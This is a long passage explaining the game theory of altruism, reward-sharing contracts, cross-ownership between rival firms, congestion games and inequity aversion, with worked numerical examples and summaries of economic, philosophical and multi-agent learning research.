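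Suppose that four players can contribute to a public good. Each has one unit to keep or give, and every unit given returns 0.4 to each of the four, including the giver. A player who gives a unit loses 0.6 net, and the other three gain 1.2 between them. If players put a weight of 1 on their own payoff and a on each of the others', giving is dominant when 1.2a ≥ 0.6, so a must be at least 0.5. Under a contract that divides the rest of each player's payoff equally among the other three, this means that each player may keep at most 40 per cent of their own payoff.

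This percentage matches the private return of 0.4. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives the threshold as k/n, where k is the multiplier on contributions (here 1.6) and n is the number of players. With the same multiplier and 16 players, each could keep only 10 per cent, although the weight needed on each of the others would rise only to 0.6.

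### Learning agents

The 2025 article extends the self-interest level to games in which agents act over many steps and can cooperate to varying degrees. These games have too many strategies to list, so Willis and colleagues estimated the level by experiment. They first trained agents to maximise their own rewards. Then they made the agents share more and more of those rewards, and looked for the largest share an agent could keep while the group's total was not statistically worse than the best they had measured. Starting with selfish agents made the test harder, so if sharing led even these agents to cooperate, a selfish equilibrium probably no longer existed.

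In Commons Harvest, seven agents collect apples, which grow back more slowly as a patch empties and not at all once it is bare. Selfish agents stripped the patches. The group averaged 295 apples when agents kept 33 per cent of their rewards and 540 when they kept 29 per cent. The estimated self-interest level lies between the two percentages, which correspond to weighting each of the six other agents' rewards at 0.33 and 0.4 relative to an agent's own.

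Clean Up, which also has seven agents, requires some of them to clean a river so that apples can grow. Its estimated level was between 25 and 29 per cent. In one recorded run, an agent cleaned full-time, harvested no apples, and relied on its share of what the others harvested.

Sharing payoffs didn't help the five agents in Externality Mushrooms, a game where they choose between mushrooms that reward the eater and mushrooms that reward others. The game turned out not to be a social dilemma, because agents were generally better off using the cooperative strategy, and the group did best when one agent used the selfish one.

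These estimates depend on how the agents learn. Willis and colleagues used five training runs per game. In both dilemmas, agents that had never learnt to compete with others reached cooperation at a slightly higher retained share, but more slowly. The results are therefore evidence about where learning leads and don't prove that cooperation is dominant.

### Ownership

Exchanging shares in businesses can have the same effect as a reward-transfer contract. If two founders who each own a whole firm exchange stakes of σ, each then owns 1 − σ of their own firm and σ of the other's. If each still makes the decisions for their own firm and maximises personal income, the relative weight on the other firm's profit is again σ/(1 − σ). Mutual stakes of 40 per cent would make cooperation dominant in the standard example.

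The formula changes if the firms themselves hold the stakes and each manager maximises the total value of their firm. Each firm's value then includes a share of the other's value, as with two people who care about each other's happiness, so the weight on the other firm's profit is σ. With mutual stakes of 40 per cent, the firms would be playing Chicken, and cooperation would become dominant at two-thirds. *Overlapping ownership, pass-through, and product differentiation* uses one profit weight for both common ownership, where the same investors hold several rivals, and cross-ownership, where rivals hold each other. It notes that the meaning of the weight depends on the assumptions behind it.

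If only one player holds a stake in the other, only that player has a financial reason to consider the other's payoff. Suppose Row owns all of its own business and 30 per cent of Column's. If Row expects Column to defect, cooperating brings Row 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and defecting brings 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, so Row cooperates. Column has no stake in Row, so it defects. Row's behaviour changes only if the person who receives the income from the stake also makes Row's decision. An investor who holds shares in both firms but has no influence on either does not change the game.

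Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, made this distinction between financial interest and corporate control central to the economics of partial ownership. They developed a framework for judging stakes among rivals that parallels the usual analysis of mergers, and examined several ways to measure the effects. Hunold and Schluetter draw on their work to explain that when a stake brings influence over the other firm, that firm takes account of the holder's objectives, as if it had a stake in the holder.

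When one owner controls both firms but has only a small financial interest in one of them, their joint profit can be lower than under a full merger. Suppose Row's owner holds 25 per cent of Column and decides for both firms. Mutual cooperation gives the owner 3 + 0.75 = 3.75, while having Row defect and Column cooperate gives the owner 5. The owner therefore chooses the second option, which leaves Column with nothing and reduces joint profit from 6 to 5. Someone who fully owned both firms would choose mutual cooperation.

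### The antitrust objection

For rival firms, cooperation often means charging high prices, and the payoff table doesn't include the customers who pay them. A share in each other's profits large enough to end a damaging contest between two firms also gives them a reason not to undercut each other. An AI developer with a stake in a rival, for example, would have more reason to avoid a dangerous race but also more reason to keep its prices high.

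Suppose that two firms make the same product at no cost and sell it at a price of 12 minus their combined output. If both are selfish, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If the founders exchange stakes of 20 per cent, each gives the other firm's profit a weight of 0.25 relative to their own firm's. Output falls to about 3.7 units each, the price rises to about 4.6 and each firm earns about 17. At a weight of 1, each makes 3 units, the price is 6 and each earns 18, the most that two equal firms can earn.

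Apt and Schäfer found an infinite selfishness level for price and quantity competition of this kind. When joint profit is at its highest, a firm that slightly increases its output gains much more than the pair loses, so only a weight of 1 completely removes the incentive to do so. Smaller stakes still move the price part of the way toward the level that maximizes joint profit, which is why competition authorities care about them.

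In 2007 the UK Competition Commission blocked the pay-television company BSkyB from acquiring a minority stake of 17.9 per cent in the broadcaster ITV, according to the economics consultancy Oxera (2018). The American Clayton Act exempts shares bought "solely for investment". Scott Morton and Hovenkamp (2018) examine this exemption and cite the legal scholar David Gilo, who argued that it would prevent most challenges to passive stakes.

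How much these stakes change behaviour is less certain. In a study of carmakers from 2007 to 2021, Verboven (2022) found that cross-ownership links amounted to 5 to 9 per cent of the manufacturers' stock, against 31 to 40 per cent for common ownership, but that leaving out cross-ownership understated the average weight on competitors' profits by 41 to 105 per cent. These weights were inferred from shareholdings and do not show that prices rose. In *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, O'Brien and Waehrer (2018) reviewed research attributing weaker competition to minority holdings and concluded that it had not established this effect well.

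Cross-ownership can also help or hurt customers when firms invest in innovation. In a model by Shelegia and Spiegel (2024), it changes both price competition and the incentive to invest, because each firm gives some weight to the profit that its innovation takes from its rival. The effect on customers depends on the size and symmetry of the stakes and on the size and cost of the innovation.

### Who would sign, and what would hold them to it

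Two selfish players in the standard example have a good reason to sign the contract, which raises each one's payoff from 1 to 3. But each could do even better with a one-sided deal. When Row had a 30 per cent stake in Column, Row cooperated, Column defected, and Column kept 3.5 after paying Row its share. Column would therefore prefer giving Row such a stake for nothing to mutual cooperation. Row could make Column the same offer. If both did so at once, each would weight the other's payoff at about 0.43 of its own, and they would be playing Chicken.

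Willis and colleagues point out that signing isn't always rational in games that start as Chicken. A player who expects the other to cooperate anyway can get the highest payoff by defecting and has no reason to give up part of it.

In the four-player public good, everyone ends up with 1.6 if all four sign a contract to give. If only three sign, they end up with 1.2 each, while the fourth keeps a unit and collects 1.2 from their gifts, for a total of 2.2. Anyone who expects the other three to sign would therefore rather stay out. The players could make the contract void unless all four sign, but if one refused, the other three might sign a new one without the fourth, since 1.2 is better than the 1 they get when nobody gives.

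Players with unequal payoffs must also agree on how to divide the gains. Willis and colleagues consider a version of their Prisoner's Dilemma in which Row's payoffs are three times Column's. The smallest transfers that make cooperation dominant leave Row with 6, Column with 2 and another 4 to allocate. Row can't keep this surplus, because that would restore the incentive to defect. They suggest giving it to a third party, "the lawyer", who divides it by an agreed rule among the players who cooperated.

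Willis and colleagues don't choose a method of enforcement, but they mention reputation, courts, "smart contracts" that computer code executes automatically, and programs that inspect each other before acting for their owners. Unlike a promise to cooperate, a reward-transfer contract doesn't require the parties to define cooperation or prove that someone defected. They do have to measure what each player earned, and a player who can hide income can keep more than the agreed share. The payoffs must also be transferable and worth the same to everyone, so the contract wouldn't work for the original prisoners, who can't give each other years of freedom. Shares in a company make some of this easier, since company law already governs who receives its profits. But the incentive lasts only as long as the owner keeps the shares, so a founder who can sell their stake in a rival before choosing a move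 has made no commitment.

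## When altruism leaves the dilemma in place or creates a new one

Every Prisoner's Dilemma has some weight on the other player's payoff at which cooperation becomes dominant. That weight differs between games, so people who care enough about each other to escape one dilemma can still face another.

### Tilley's two questions

In *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists* (1999), the philosopher John Tilley argues that Prisoner's Dilemmas could still arise if everyone were altruistic, but that a specific form of mutual altruism rules them out. He treats these as separate questions, which people often confuse.

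His argument for the yes starts from the fact that the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma rank the outcomes differently. The outcome in which Row alone cooperates is the worst for Row and the best for Column. If two players' desires guarantee that they rank all outcomes in the same order, they can't be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that each gives a weight of 0.5 to their own money and 0.5 to the other's satisfaction from money, and that satisfaction rises in step with money for both. Each then values every outcome at half the sum of the two amounts, so their rankings are identical. (This requires a common scale of satisfaction. A player who rescaled one of the two terms alone would in effect be changing the weights.)

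Tilley then changes the weights to 0.45 for oneself and 0.55 for the other and gives the players a game with these dollar prizes.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 20, 20 | 40, 0 |
| **Row defects** | 0, 40 | 19, 19 |

Selfish players earn more by cooperating whatever the other does, so both cooperate and get $20 each. For the altruists, mutual cooperation is worth 20 and mutual defection 19. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets all $40 but values that outcome at only 0.45 × 40 = 18, while the defector values it at 0.55 × 40 = 22. Defection is therefore dominant for the altruists, and each ends with $19 instead of $20, so their altruism has created a Prisoner's Dilemma that selfish players would not face.

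These players have a weight a of 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, so they care slightly more about each other than about themselves. Caring slightly less about the other player than about oneself has a similar effect. If players give their own payoff a weight of 0.55 and the other's 0.45 in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 40, R = 20, P = 19 and S = 0, defecting on a cooperator is worth 22, mutual cooperation 20, mutual defection 19 and cooperating with a defector 18, so the dilemma survives. Unless the weights are exactly equal, the two players value an outcome in which only one defects differently, and a dilemma is possible whenever the values of mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fall between those two values.

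Tilley concludes that we can expect plenty of Prisoner's Dilemmas in the actual world, since most people are somewhat altruistic but few have this exact kind of altruism. His argument shows that some dilemmas survive, but not how many. We can get a rough idea by fixing T and S and drawing two numbers at random between them, with the larger as R and the smaller as P. The fraction of these games that remain Prisoner's Dilemmas at a weight of a is ((1 − a)/(1 + a))², which is 4/9 at a weight of 0.2, 1/9 at 0.5, and 1/100 at 0.45/0.55 (about 0.82). At 0.5, cooperation is dominant in 2/9 of the games, and the other two-thirds are divided evenly between assurance games and Chicken. Real conflicts aren't random draws, but the calculation suggests that moderate altruism removes most Prisoner's Dilemmas while often leaving players with a choice that depends on what they expect of each other.

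Even exactly equal concern for both players' payoffs can do harm, because it can give players the same coordination problem as complete altruists in games where selfish players have none. In another of Tilley's games, selfish players are sure to cooperate and get $9 each. Mutual defection also pays $9 each, so altruists who weigh both payoffs equally may choose different actions and get $10 between them instead of $18.

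### Two people who care only about each other

Tilley calls a player who cares only about the other's satisfaction a pure altruist. Suppose two pure altruists can each give a gift that lowers the giver's material payoff by 2 and raises the receiver's by 1. Each player's effective payoff is the other's material payoff.

| | Column gives | Column keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Row gives** | −1, −1 | 1, −2 |
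| **Row keeps** | −2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Row prefers giving to keeping whether Column gives (−1 rather than −2) or keeps (1 rather than 0). Giving is dominant for both players, yet each makes the other worse off by giving. By their own altruistic standard, both would have done better if neither had given.

Row controls only Row's own gift, which raises Column's payoff by 1. Column is harmed by Column's own gift, which Row would like to prevent but can't. In general, two pure altruists are in the same position as two selfish players who have swapped payoffs. Swapping the players' payoffs in any Prisoner's Dilemma for selfish players therefore turns it into one for pure altruists.

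The dilemma can arise even when players still care about their own payoffs. If a is the weight each player puts on the other's payoff, giving is dominant when a × 1 is more than 2, so the dilemma arises for any players who value the other's payoff at more than twice their own. Few people do, and the case matters mainly because it shows that more altruism isn't always better. At a weight of 1 or less, nobody would give a present worth less to the receiver than it costs the giver.

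### Putting one's own children first

Unselfish people can also differ in whom they want to help. In a 1979 article, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked whether common-sense morality is self-defeating. *The Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on a University of Hong Kong philosophy site, explains that he applied the dilemma to people whose goals differ but come from the same moral theory.

Suppose two parents believe that everyone should put their own children first. Each can give their own child a benefit of 2 or the other's child a benefit of 3. If both help their own child, each child gets 2. If both help the other's child, each gets 3. If both help the same child, that child gets 5 and the other gets nothing. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, each parent's dominant strategy is to help their own child, so both children get 2 instead of 3.

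Neither parent is being selfish. Loving their own children more wouldn't change their choices, because it would multiply all of a parent's payoffs by the same number and leave their ranking the same. Concern for the other parent's child would help. The thresholds coincide at 2/3, so helping that child becomes dominant once each parent gives the child at least two-thirds of the weight they give their own.

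The two saints who wanted to feed children in different cities faced a similar conflict, but Parfit's parents agree on what morality requires. When both parents follow their shared rule, each achieves the aim it gives them less well than if both had broken it. Parfit used such cases to argue that any moral theory of this kind is self-defeating. A defender could reply that a parent's duty to a child doesn't depend on what happens when all parents do theirs. That may save the rule as an account of duty, but the defender still has to accept that the children do worse when both parents follow it.

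### When altruism makes repeated cooperation easier

Altruism changes how high q, the probability of another round, must be for Nash's threat of permanent defection to sustain cooperation. Let G be what a player gains in the round when they defect, and L what they lose in each later round. Continuing to cooperate is at least as good as defecting when

q ≥ G/(G + L).

In the donation game, a defector saves c but deprives the other of b, so for a player with weight a the gain is G = c − ab. After the breakdown, each player gets 0 per round instead of b − c. An altruist minds the other's loss as well, so L = (1 + a)(b − c). The condition becomes

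q ≥ (c − ab)/(b − ac).

Selfish players can sustain cooperation only if q, the probability that their relationship continues, is at least c/b, which is 1/3 when b = 3 and c = 1. If each player instead puts a weight of a = 0.2 on the other's payoff, the gain from defecting falls from 1 to 0.4 and the loss in each later round rises from 2 to 2.4, so q need only be 0.4/2.8 = 1/7. Altruists can therefore sustain cooperation in a relationship that is much more likely to end. Their threat to punish defection by defecting is still credible, because a player with any weight below c/b prefers to defect against a defector. When the weight reaches c/b, the required q falls to zero and the players no longer need a threat.

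### When altruism makes it harder

Bernheim and Stark (1988) argue in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* that altruists have difficulty enforcing agreements because they may be extremely reluctant to punish betrayal. This problem does not show up in the donation game because players either cooperate fully or do nothing. After cooperation breaks down, moderate altruists do nothing, just as selfish players would.

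Suppose instead that two neighbours can give each other basic help, full help or none. Basic help costs the giver 1 and is worth 10 to the receiver, while full help costs 4 and is worth 16. In a single round, selfish neighbours give nothing. Neighbours who put a weight of 0.2 on each other's payoff give basic help, because 0.2 × 10 is more than 1. They don't give full help, because it would cost them 3 more and the extra 6 for the receiver is worth only 1.2 to them. In a repeated game, both pairs could try to sustain full help by threatening to return permanently to their single-round behaviour.

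| | Selfish neighbours | Neighbours with a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Material payoff to each under full help | 12 | 12 |
| Material payoff to each after a breakdown | 0 | 9 |
| Gain from defecting once (G) | 4 | 1.8 |
| Loss in each later round (L) | 12 | 3.6 |
| Lowest q that sustains full help | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Altruism makes betrayal less tempting, but it weakens the threat of a breakdown even more, because it makes the breakdown milder. If q is 0.3, the selfish neighbours can sustain full help and earn 12 each per round, while the altruists can't sustain it by this threat and earn only 9. The altruists would still be better off than the selfish pair if both relationships broke down.

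Altruism raises the q that players need when it reduces the later loss, L, by a larger proportion than the immediate gain, G. This happens among the neighbours, where altruism cuts the gain by 55 per cent and the loss by 70 per cent. In the donation game, altruism shrinks the gain and increases the loss, so it can only lower the q that players need.

In *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, Alger and Weibull (2017) reworked a numerical example from Bernheim and Stark in which two people share consumption goods. They found that even a small degree of altruism raised the patience needed for cooperation by 40 per cent. Complete altruists needed no such patience because they had nothing to gain from deviating.

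Alger and Weibull also show that the threat of permanent mutual defection can lose credibility when players are moderately altruistic. In the standard example with a = 0.5, which is Chicken, a player facing a permanent defector would rather cooperate, so this threat can't sustain cooperation at any q.

Other threats can still work in both cases. In the standard example, the players could agree that after a betrayal the betrayer cooperates from then on while the victim defects. Both would carry this out, because it is an equilibrium of Chicken. The betrayer's payoff falls from 4.5 to 2.5 per round, so q need only be 0.2, compared with 0.5 for selfish players. The neighbours could withhold all help for one round after a betrayal, then return to full help, restarting the punishment if either deviated. This would sustain full help at q = 0.3. Altruism therefore weakens one kind of threat, but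 players who can design a better one may not need more patience than selfish players.

Bernheim and Stark add that altruism invites exploitation, which can leave everyone in a family worse off. Alger and Weibull give an example from earlier work by Lindbeck and Weibull, in which people who know their relatives will help them in old age save too little when young. All of them would gain if they could commit not to help.

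### Stakes in rival firms

Cross-ownership between competitors raises the same problem, where cooperation means keeping prices high and breakdown means a price war. David Malueg's *Collusive Behavior and Partial Ownership of Rivals* (working paper 1990, journal article 1992) found that cross-ownership can make collusion easier or harder to sustain. Firms with stakes in each other bear part of the harm they do by breaking an agreement, but they also compete less fiercely once it has collapsed.

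The two effects nearly cancel in the earlier example of two firms that sell at a price of 12 minus their combined output. If they agree to produce 3 units each, a selfish owner gains 2.25 by breaking the agreement once and loses 2 in each later round, so the agreement holds only if q is at least 0.53. If the founders exchange stakes of 20 per cent, the gain falls to about 1.27 and the loss to about 1.20, so the required q falls only to about 0.51. With a different demand curve, exchanging stakes could raise the required q.

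Gilo, Moshe and Spiegel (2006), in *Partial cross ownership and tacit collusion*, studied firms that sell identical products and compete on price. If collusion breaks down, these firms undercut each other until their profits disappear. As in the donation game, this punishment is equally harsh whether or not the firms own stakes in each other. A larger stake never makes collusion harder, but whether it makes collusion easier depends on the pattern of ownership across the industry.

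Benndorf and Odenkirchen (2021) tested this kind of market in a laboratory. Firms that repeatedly met the same partners colluded more when they held shares in each other, as the theory predicts. But average prices rose with the size of the stakes even when firms met only once, which standard equilibrium theory doesn't predict. Stakes may therefore soften competition after collusion breaks down, even in markets where the theory predicts no such effect.

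### Losses from altruism in congestion games

Computer scientists have measured the effect of altruism on larger groups in congestion games, where people choose among roads, network links or machines that slow down as more people use them. Their usual measure is the price of anarchy, the total delay in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total delay possible. A value of 1 means every equilibrium has the lowest possible total delay.

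In 2010 Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues proved a surprising result for games with a finite number of players and delays that rise linearly with use. If everyone puts a weight of a between 0 and 1 on others' costs, the price of anarchy is

(5 + 4a)/(2 + a),

in the notation that Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, use to restate it. It rises from 2.5 for selfish players to 3 for complete altruists. The bound is tight, so some games come as close to it as one likes.

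An example with two drivers shows why. Each has their own road, which takes 10 minutes if one car uses it and 20 minutes per car if two do. Each can instead take a detour along the other driver's road and a slow stretch that adds 15 minutes. If both stay on their own roads, each takes 10 minutes, for a total of 20. Selfish drivers do this because their own road is faster whatever the other driver does.

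Suppose that two complete altruists both start on the detours, at 25 minutes each. A driver who returned to their own road would save 5 minutes but add 10 to the other's journey, since the other is using that road. Both therefore stay on the detours and spend a total of 50 minutes instead of 20. If the slow stretch took 20 minutes, they could still be stuck, at a total of 60 minutes. This is three times the minimum, the bound that Caragiannis and colleagues proved.

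Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, explain that more outcomes are stable among altruists because they hesitate to make moves that would burden others. These additional outcomes include both good and bad ones. The paper's upper bound on the ratio of the best equilibrium's cost to the minimum possible cost falls from 2 for selfish players to 1 for complete altruists. Altruism may therefore help a group that can choose its equilibrium, even though it can trap other groups in a bad one.

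The worst-case bounds also vary with the type of game.

| Type of game | Selfish players | Complete altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Finite number of players, linear delays | 2.5 | 3 |
| Same, but all pick one resource from the same list | 4/3 | 1 |
| Very many players, each with a negligible effect, linear delays | 4/3 | 1 |
| n players split the fixed cost of what they use | n | no upper limit |
| Players build facilities that may duplicate each other | 2 | 2 |

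These figures describe the worst possible case in each class, not the typical one. Chen and colleagues knew of no systematic real-world study of which effect is more common.

They also assume, in this table, that everyone is equally altruistic. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, considered traffic in which some vehicles, such as benevolent self-driving cars, are completely altruistic and the rest are selfish. He found that this mixture can cause more congestion than selfishness alone, and that the possible harm is greatest when half the traffic is altruistic. His bound on this harm applies to networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) argues that altruism improves traffic in networks of this type, so the harm may depend on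 further assumptions.

Bilò and Vinci (2024), in *Enhancing the Efficiency of Altruism and Taxes in Affine Congestion Games*, propose a remedy for the finite games in which altruism does harm. Someone announces the plan with the lowest total travel time. Each player then considers the delay they would cause if everyone else followed the plan, rather than the delay they would cause given the others' actual choices. If players give that delay the same weight as their own travel time, the price of anarchy falls to 1. For the two stranded drivers, the plan is for each to use their own road. A driver on the detour now counts 25 minutes of their own time plus 10 minutes of delay to the other driver, who would be on that road under the plan. Returning to their own road takes 20 minutes and would delay nobody under the plan, so both drivers return.

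## Inequity aversion and the need for assurance

An altruist with a fixed weight values the other player's payoff equally whether that player is ahead or behind. Many people are less even-handed. They will give something up for a partner who has less than they do, but they resent a partner who has more. The economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A theory of fairness, competition and cooperation*, call this attitude inequity aversion. If two players have material payoffs x₁ and x₂, the effective payoff of player 1 is

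U₁ = x₁ − α × max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β × max(x₁ − x₂, 0).

The α term applies only when player 1 is behind, and the β term only when player 1 is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α. They base the last condition on an experiment in which people ranked divisions of money between themselves and someone else, and disliked being behind more than being ahead. A player with β = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At β = 1 they would be willing to throw the dollar away to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 who is behind would pay a dollar to make the other lose $1.25.

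The model is equivalent to placing a weight a on the other player's payoff, with a sign that depends on who is ahead. A player who is ahead acts like an altruist with a = β/(1 − β), and a player who is behind acts like a spiteful player with a = −α/(1 + α). With α = 1 and β = 0.6, the weight is 1.5 when the player is ahead and −0.5 when behind.

### Why defecting on a defector stays best

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, inequity aversion lowers the value of the two unequal outcomes and leaves the two equal ones unchanged. Row's effective payoffs are as follows.

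| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | R | S − α(T − S) |
| **Row defects** | T − β(T − S) | P |

Against a cooperator, Row does at least as well by cooperating when R ≥ T − β(T − S), or

β ≥ (T − R)/(T − S).

In the standard example this is 2/5 = 0.4. A β of 0.4 corresponds to an altruistic weight of 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, which is also the altruist's threshold against a cooperator.

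Against a defector, Row gets P by defecting and S − α(T − S) by cooperating. S is lower than P, and the α term can only reduce the payoff from cooperating. β makes no difference, because a player who cooperates with a defector is never ahead. Defecting is therefore the best response to a defector for every α and β that the model allows.

If both players have a high enough β, the effective game is an assurance game. If only one of them does, the other will defect whatever happens, and the fair-minded player will respond by defecting too. Cooperation is not dominant in either case.

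| | Altruism (weight a) | Inequity aversion (α, β) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with a cooperator if | a ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) | β ≥ (T − R)/(T − S) |
| In the standard example | a ≥ 2/3 | β ≥ 0.4 |
| Cooperate with a defector if | a ≥ (P − S)/(T − P) | never |
| In the standard example | a ≥ 1/4 | never |
| Strong concern leads to | dominant cooperation | an assurance game |

### How sure a player has to be

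Let q again be the probability that a player assigns to the other's cooperating. Cooperating instead of defecting gains the player β(T − S) − (T − R) if the other cooperates and costs them P − S + α(T − S) if the other defects. It is the better choice on average when

q ≥ [P − S + α(T − S)] / [P − S + α(T − S) + β(T − S) − (T − R)].

In the standard example with α = 1 and β = 0.6, mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each player and defecting on a cooperator is worth 2, so a player gains 1 by cooperating if the other cooperates. Mutual defection is worth 1 and cooperating with a defector is worth −5, so a player loses 6 by cooperating if the other defects. Cooperating therefore makes sense only if the player is at least 6/7 (about 86 per cent) sure that the other will cooperate.

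A stronger dislike of being behind raises this figure. With β still at 0.6, it is 11/12 for a player with α = 2 and 21/22 for one with α = 4. A stronger dislike of being ahead lowers it slightly. Since α is never smaller than β, the possible loss from cooperating is larger than the possible gain in every Prisoner's Dilemma. An inequity-averse player will therefore cooperate only if more than half sure that the other will too. One who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect will defect, however much they care about fairness.

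The players need less assurance if one of them moves first and the other sees the move. A second mover with a high enough β matches the first mover's choice. Fehr and Schmidt point out that even a selfish first mover then has a reason to cooperate. They cite experiments in which first movers cooperated much more often than players who chose simultaneously.

Inequity aversion may not sustain mutual cooperation as an equilibrium when the players' payoffs are unequal. Suppose that all of Row's payoffs in the standard example are three times as large. Mutual cooperation now gives Row 9 and Column 3, which is worth 3 − 6α to Column. If Column defects on a cooperating Row, Column gets 5 and Row gets nothing, which is worth 5 − 5β to Column. Column would cooperate only if 5β were at least 2 + 6α, which is impossible if β ≤ α. An altruistic Column would need to put a weight of only 2/9 on Row's payoff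 to cooperate with a cooperating Row, because cooperating gives Row 9 more and Column only 2 less.

### Concern for one's share, the total or the worst off

Ockenfels and Bolton (2000), in *ERC*, offer another model of how people care about the distribution of payoffs. They assume that people want both a higher payoff for themselves and a share of the total close to the average. Cooperation isn't dominant in this model either, because a player who switches from defecting to cooperating against a defector loses money and also goes from an equal share to a smaller one. In the standard example, their share drops from a half to nothing.

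A player who dislikes having too large a share may still cooperate with a cooperator, because a defector would get all the points. Adding ten points to every payoff would weaken this motive, since the defector would then get 15 of 25 points, or 60 per cent. Fehr and Schmidt's model uses differences between payoffs, so the extra points would not change its predictions.

Charness and Rabin, whose working paper is titled *Social Preferences*, proposed a model in which people care about the group's total payoff and about whoever has least. Leaving out the part of their theory that deals with reciprocity, the effective payoff for two players can be written as

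U₁ = (1 − λ)x₁ + λ[δ × min(x₁, x₂) + (1 − δ)(x₁ + x₂)].

Here λ is the strength of the player's social concern, and δ is the share of that concern placed on the worse-off player's payoff rather than the total payoff. The model reduces to ordinary altruism with a = λ when δ = 0, and to inequity aversion with β = λ and α = 0 when δ = 1. In the standard example, a player cooperates with a cooperator if λ ≥ 2/(3 + 2δ), and with a defector if λ ≥ 1/(4(1 − δ)).

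| Part of the concern that goes to the worse-off player (δ) | λ needed against a cooperator | λ needed against a defector | Game at a high λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 1/4 | dominant cooperation |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | dominant cooperation |
| 1 | 2/5 | no λ is enough | assurance game |

Cooperation can be dominant in this model because players value the total payoff. Cooperating with a defector raises the total from 2 to 5, and a player who values the total may prefer this even though the defector receives all of it. Concern for the worse-off player discourages cooperating with a defector, because the cooperator becomes the one worse off. A moderate amount of this concern still helps, since it also discourages exploiting a cooperator. The λ needed for dominance falls from 2/3 at δ = 0 to 1/2 at δ = 1/2. Above δ = 3/4, cooperation cannot be dominant.

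The result also depends on the material payoffs. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, cooperating with a defector doesn't increase the total, so any concern for the worse-off player prevents cooperation from becoming dominant. In general, a player cooperates with a defector only if they value the defector's gain for its own sake. Players in Fehr and Schmidt's model and in Ockenfels and Bolton's don't value that gain when the defector already has the higher payoff.

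### A few free-riders can end cooperation

With n players, Fehr and Schmidt assume that each compares their payoff with everyone else's:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − [αᵢ/(n − 1)] Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ/(n − 1)] Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

where the sums run over all the other players j. Dividing by n − 1 keeps α and β from counting for more in larger groups. Players care about the gaps between themselves and others, but not about gaps among the others.

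In the public good from section 3, let m be the return that each unit given brings to every member. A player who gives a unit loses 1 − m and reduces their lead over each of the others by one unit, which is worth at most β to them. Giving nothing is therefore a dominant strategy if m + β is less than 1. With m = 0.4, anyone whose β is below 0.6 does best by free-riding, even if they care quite a lot about fairness.

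Players with a higher β will give if enough others do. Suppose that m = 0.4 and that one member of a group of four free-rides while the other three give. If a giver with α = 1 and β = 0.6 keeps a unit instead, they gain 0.6 in money. Keeping it also reduces the free-rider's lead over them, which raises their utility by α/3, or 0.33, but it puts them ahead of the two remaining givers, which lowers their utility by 2β/3, or 0.4. The net gain is about 0.53, so this player stops giving. The decision is the same for any α and β that the model allows, so a single free-rider is enough to end all contributions. An altruist with a weight of 0.5 on each of the others, by contrast, gives whatever the others do.

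Fehr and Schmidt prove that nobody contributes in equilibrium once the number of free-riders exceeds m(n − 1)/2. In a group of ten, two free-riders are enough when m is 0.3, and four when it is 0.75. Fewer may be enough if the other players strongly dislike being behind. If there are few enough free-riders, the others can keep contributing, but there is always also an equilibrium in which nobody contributes.

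Experimental results are consistent with the direction of these results. Fehr and Schmidt collected studies of repeated public goods games with a total of 1,042 subjects and looked at the last round, when contributing can no longer influence later rounds. On average, 73 per cent of subjects contributed nothing. In experiments by Isaac and Walker, the figure was 83 per cent when m was 0.3 and 57 per cent when it was 0.75.

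### Punishment reverses the effect of α

In an experiment by Fehr and Gächter, groups of four played a public goods game with m = 0.4. In one version, players could pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing who had contributed. If everyone were selfish, no one would pay to do this, so the threat shouldn't change contributions. Yet roughly 80 per cent of subjects contributed everything in the last round with punishment, although most of the same people contributed little or nothing in the last round without it.

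Inequity aversion can explain why someone would pay to punish. Suppose that each of four players has one unit, and that reducing another player's earnings costs 0.2 for each unit taken away. Three players are selfish and one, the enforcer, has α = 4 and β = 0.6. If everyone contributes their unit, each ends with 1.6. If one selfish player keeps theirs, that player gets 2.2 and the others get 1.2. The enforcer then spends 0.25 to reduce the free-rider's earnings by 1.25, which leaves both with 0.95, so the free-rider would have earned more by contributing. Punishing puts the enforcer behind the two other contributors, but it still gives the enforcer a higher effective payoff (0.28) than leaving the free-rider a full unit ahead (−0.13).

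At these prices, one enforcer with β of at least 0.6 and α above 1.5 is enough to keep three selfish players contributing. Two enforcers can share the cost, so an α of 1 is enough for each. A strong dislike of being behind makes cooperation harder without punishment, but it also makes the threat to punish credible.

Fehr and Schmidt argue that Ockenfels and Bolton's model cannot easily explain this result. Contributors who care only about how they compare with the group's average can lower that average equally well by punishing another contributor, so they have no particular reason to single out the free-rider.

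But punishment doesn't determine how much people will contribute, because every level from nothing to the full amount is an equilibrium if the group has suitable enforcers. Fehr and Schmidt expect players to settle on full contributions because that outcome is both equal and best for everyone. This is plausible, but it is an additional assumption about what players expect of one another.

### The assumed population

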